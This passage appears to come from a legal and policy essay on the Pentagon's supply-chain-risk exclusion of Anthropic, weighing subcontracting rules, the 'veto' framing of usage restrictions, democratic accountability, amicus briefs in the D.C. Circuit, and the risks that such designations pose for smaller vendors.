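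The Pentagon's best argument for going beyond its ordinary purchasing powers is that a vendor it drops can still supply it through another company's product. It told Lin that those powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules already limit some subcontracts with excluded companies. The Pentagon could also use its contracts to bar prime contractors from supplying models with use restrictions. This would meet the same need without describing the developer as a security risk.

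"Veto" is also inaccurate for much of what Anthropic sought, since the government could still do the work by other means. The word fits better when the government has no substitute for the vendor, or when the vendor asks to approve exceptions in real time, as Michael testified Anthropic had suggested. On surveillance, a flat ban written in advance gives the vendor less power over operations than a ban with exceptions that only the vendor can grant.

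Citizens can also object that neither side is accountable enough. Voters did not choose Amodei, and they cannot inspect Anthropic's terms for classified work. But Congress has never voted to let the Pentagon use a language model to profile people from purchased location records. The profiling may be lawful only because Congress has not considered it, so Anthropic's refusal would not necessarily block a democratic decision.

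The freedom to decline government business has its own democratic value. People who object to a programme can refuse to work on it, and companies owned and run by such people can refuse to sell to it. Briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit came from Catholic theologians, retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, among others. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported Anthropic, accepted in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Congress had given the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks, but it objected to how the Pentagon had used that power.

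Henderson's main worry was that, under the majority's reading, a company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A company that expects a security designation if it refuses has to weigh its principles against the effect on its other customers, its investors and every contractor that uses its product, as well as the lost contract revenue.

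A small vendor would be in a worse position than Anthropic, which could afford to sue in two courts at once and had a product the government still wanted. Anthropic got its first order in California within 17 days of suing, but the exclusion under § 4713 stayed in force throughout. A start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors might go out of business before it won its case.
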